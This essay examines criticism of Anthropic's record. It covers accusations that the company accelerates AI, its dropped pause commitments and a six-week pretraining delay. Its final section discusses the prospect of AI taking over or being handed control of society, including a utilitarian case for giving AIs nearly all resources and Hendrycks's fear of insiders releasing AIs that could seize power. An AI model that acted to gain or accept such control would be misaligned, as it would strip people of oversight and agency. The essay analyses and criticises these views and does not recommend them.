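In 2025 a long essay on LessWrong argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists". LessWrong is an open forum, so no editor commissioned or checked the essay, and its author acknowledged presenting only the case against the company. The essay drew heavily on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao.

The author's main complaint was that Amodei and his close colleagues had sped up AI twice. At OpenAI they led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. In one version from 2020, a model's prediction error fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computing power would therefore multiply the error by

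10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89,

a reduction of about 11%. That sounds modest, but it told every company that spending more would reliably produce a better model. At Anthropic, the author continued, the same people competed to build the best models while favouring voluntary safeguards, weakening regulation and forming military ties. The author wanted the safety community to stop treating Anthropic as a company that puts safety first.

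An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong, and promised to quit if the company crossed any of the lines the employee had written down. Tallinn pointed out that Bankman-Fried had not taken part in the first investment round. Another reader agreed that releasing GPT-3 had sped up AI development without directly benefiting safety, but saw indirect benefits in having the field led by companies that understood the danger.

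Others objected that the label "moderate accelerationists" suggested motives most people at Anthropic do not have. The author answered that it described what the researchers did, and that they obviously had safety concerns and had tried to delay releases. The label is misleading, but the charge about GPT-3 and the scaling laws is strong. The charge is weaker for Anthropic's first two years, when the company held back an early version of Claude.

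### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first", and of using its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public. In the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures for the new statement within a week.

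Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories "rarely agree on anything about AI". Soares, Tegmark and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Émile Torres, who thinks both camps believe in the same utopia, also signed. They could agree on the statement because it proposes neither a law nor a pause. A few signatories also had ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, has advised xAI for a token salary.

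Constantin summarises three charges that accompanied the Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They allege that Anthropic warns about self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, has dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and has lobbied to weaken safety bills. The change to the pause commitments is documented. The lobbying charge is incomplete, because Anthropic backed California's 2025 law when other leading companies did not.

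Amodei wrote twelve days later that his strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" before others build unsafe AI. But Anthropic has competed to build the best model since 2023, so in practice his strategy is hard to distinguish from rushing.

The organisers singled out Anthropic because, in their view, it is the only one of the rivals that presents itself as a safety company. They did not say that it was the most dangerous. Tegmark could therefore sign the statement even though his own institute had ranked Anthropic first for safety, with a grade of only C+.

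The next day, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. The Center for AI Safety also publishes AI Frontiers, the online magazine where the essay appeared, so the essay and the statement are not independent signs of a revolt.

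The movement has financial and professional ties to Anthropic. Some of its largest donors have held Anthropic shares, Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both moved from Open Philanthropy to the company, and 80,000 Hours was still recommending it to engineers in 2025. But Open Philanthropy's money has also helped to fund the Center for AI Safety and supported some of Anthropic's harshest critics, which is evidence that the ties have not stopped everyone who depends on the same donors from criticizing the company.

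### The pause commitments and the six-week delay

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause training if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This sequence is probably the best evidence that Anthropic's example changed its rivals' behaviour, although the British government and the group now called METR had also been encouraging such policies.

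In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. TBPN Digest (2026), a technology news summary, gave the company's reasons as competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. The decision fits the argument for taking part in AI development, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful one. It also means Anthropic will be only as careful as competition allows, much as Bostrom's 2014 model predicts. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and rivals that had adopted similar policies could now see it retreat from the central promise.

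Amodei still says Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed that people could build AI safely. He has not specified a test for this, and the company itself would judge whether that point had been reached.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No published commitment had required the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a follow-up to his September call for a slowdown. In the passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He also said that no safety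 or security incident had prompted the decision.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much time this would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) also modelled the waiting periods that Amodei proposed. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
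|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

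In the model, the pretraining delay gains only two to three days, or 5–7% of six weeks, because other research continues in the meantime. Eli Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low, and all these estimates are very uncertain. The group that produced them wants a pause, though it praised the waiting periods.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the commercial harm even if Lifland is right about the effect on when dangerous AI arrives. But if continuing research recovers most of the lost time, the delay also sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks. If Anthropic's presence has brought dangerous AI forward by one month, it would take about twelve such delays to offset that.

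Better security could prevent a theft and better alignment could prevent an accident, so time is not the only measure. Outsiders cannot yet tell what Anthropic did with the six weeks. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that it was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Together these steps show that Anthropic will accept some losses without being forced to, but they are too small to answer the objection that it speeds up the race.

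Lifland's deeper disagreement is about how much time is needed. He expects making the risk very small to take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably to require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate, and resume slowly only if China refused. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, there is little to gain from having a careful company in the lead.

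### Should people ever hand power to AI?

Everyone discussed so far wants to prevent AI from taking control by force. In September 2026, Hendrycks warned in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* that people inside the companies might instead give control away. His target was total utilitarians, who think the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever or whatever enjoys it.

Suppose that humans receive a share x of all resources and AIs receive the rest. If each unit of resources produces wellbeing h in humans and a in AIs, total wellbeing is

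W = hx + a(1 − x).

If a is greater than h, W is highest when humans get nothing. The calculation assumes that AIs can feel pleasure and that extra resources never become less useful to them. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have discussed a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. In this formula, that lowers total wellbeing by at most 0.01%, a loss small enough that a utilitarian could accept it.

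Hendrycks worries about cases where no such compromise is available. In his example, voters decide to keep humans in charge, but utilitarian employees release AIs that could take over, because they expect the machines to create far more happiness. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction, but he thinks some might accept a risk of it.

He also says that Bostrom's institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", which threatens all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", which threatens humans. A future in which happy AIs replaced humanity would involve a large hx-risk but hardly any x-risk. People who campaign together against existential risk may therefore disagree about whether human survival is essential.

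Hendrycks's evidence about the companies is weaker. The AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because it will be fitter to survive. These figures are his impressions, not survey results. The marriages and shared houses that Hendrycks lists show ties to effective altruism, but not what moral theory anyone holds.

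*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on an effective altruism forum, calls Hendrycks's article well informed and urges effective altruists to prepare an answer. One commenter replied that disliking the conclusions of impartiality does not refute it, since slave owners would have disliked them too. Another worried that giving more weight to people one is closely connected to, as Hendrycks proposes, could justify sexism and racism.

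A utilitarian also has a good reason not to hand the future to machines soon. If they turned out to feel nothing, replacing humanity with them would destroy most of the wellbeing there is.

Hendrycks wants the government to eventually block utilitarian "insider threats" in AI companies. That would be drastic, because the government would be judging employees by their philosophy before they had done anything wrong. His essay's remarks about shrimp and family loyalty resemble the complaints in the memo that circulated in the White House later that month, though the memo's writer may not have read the essay.

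The argument reached a wider public on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also quoted Amodei's public remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and in a 2024 essay he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

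Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman also defended human agency. Both work for competitors of Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them welcome it. Someone who expects AI to take over decisions may be trying to prevent that.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He opposes letting AI govern but favours letting it do many tasks by itself, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually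 doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since Meta and OpenAI are also trying to build superintelligence.

The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction explains most of them, because an AI that drives a car does not rule anyone. But the distinction does not fit the economy he imagined in 2024, where distributing resources would be a large part of governing. Amodei also said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". This rules out a company or its staff handing control to AI, which Hendrycks fears most, but voters could still choose to do so.
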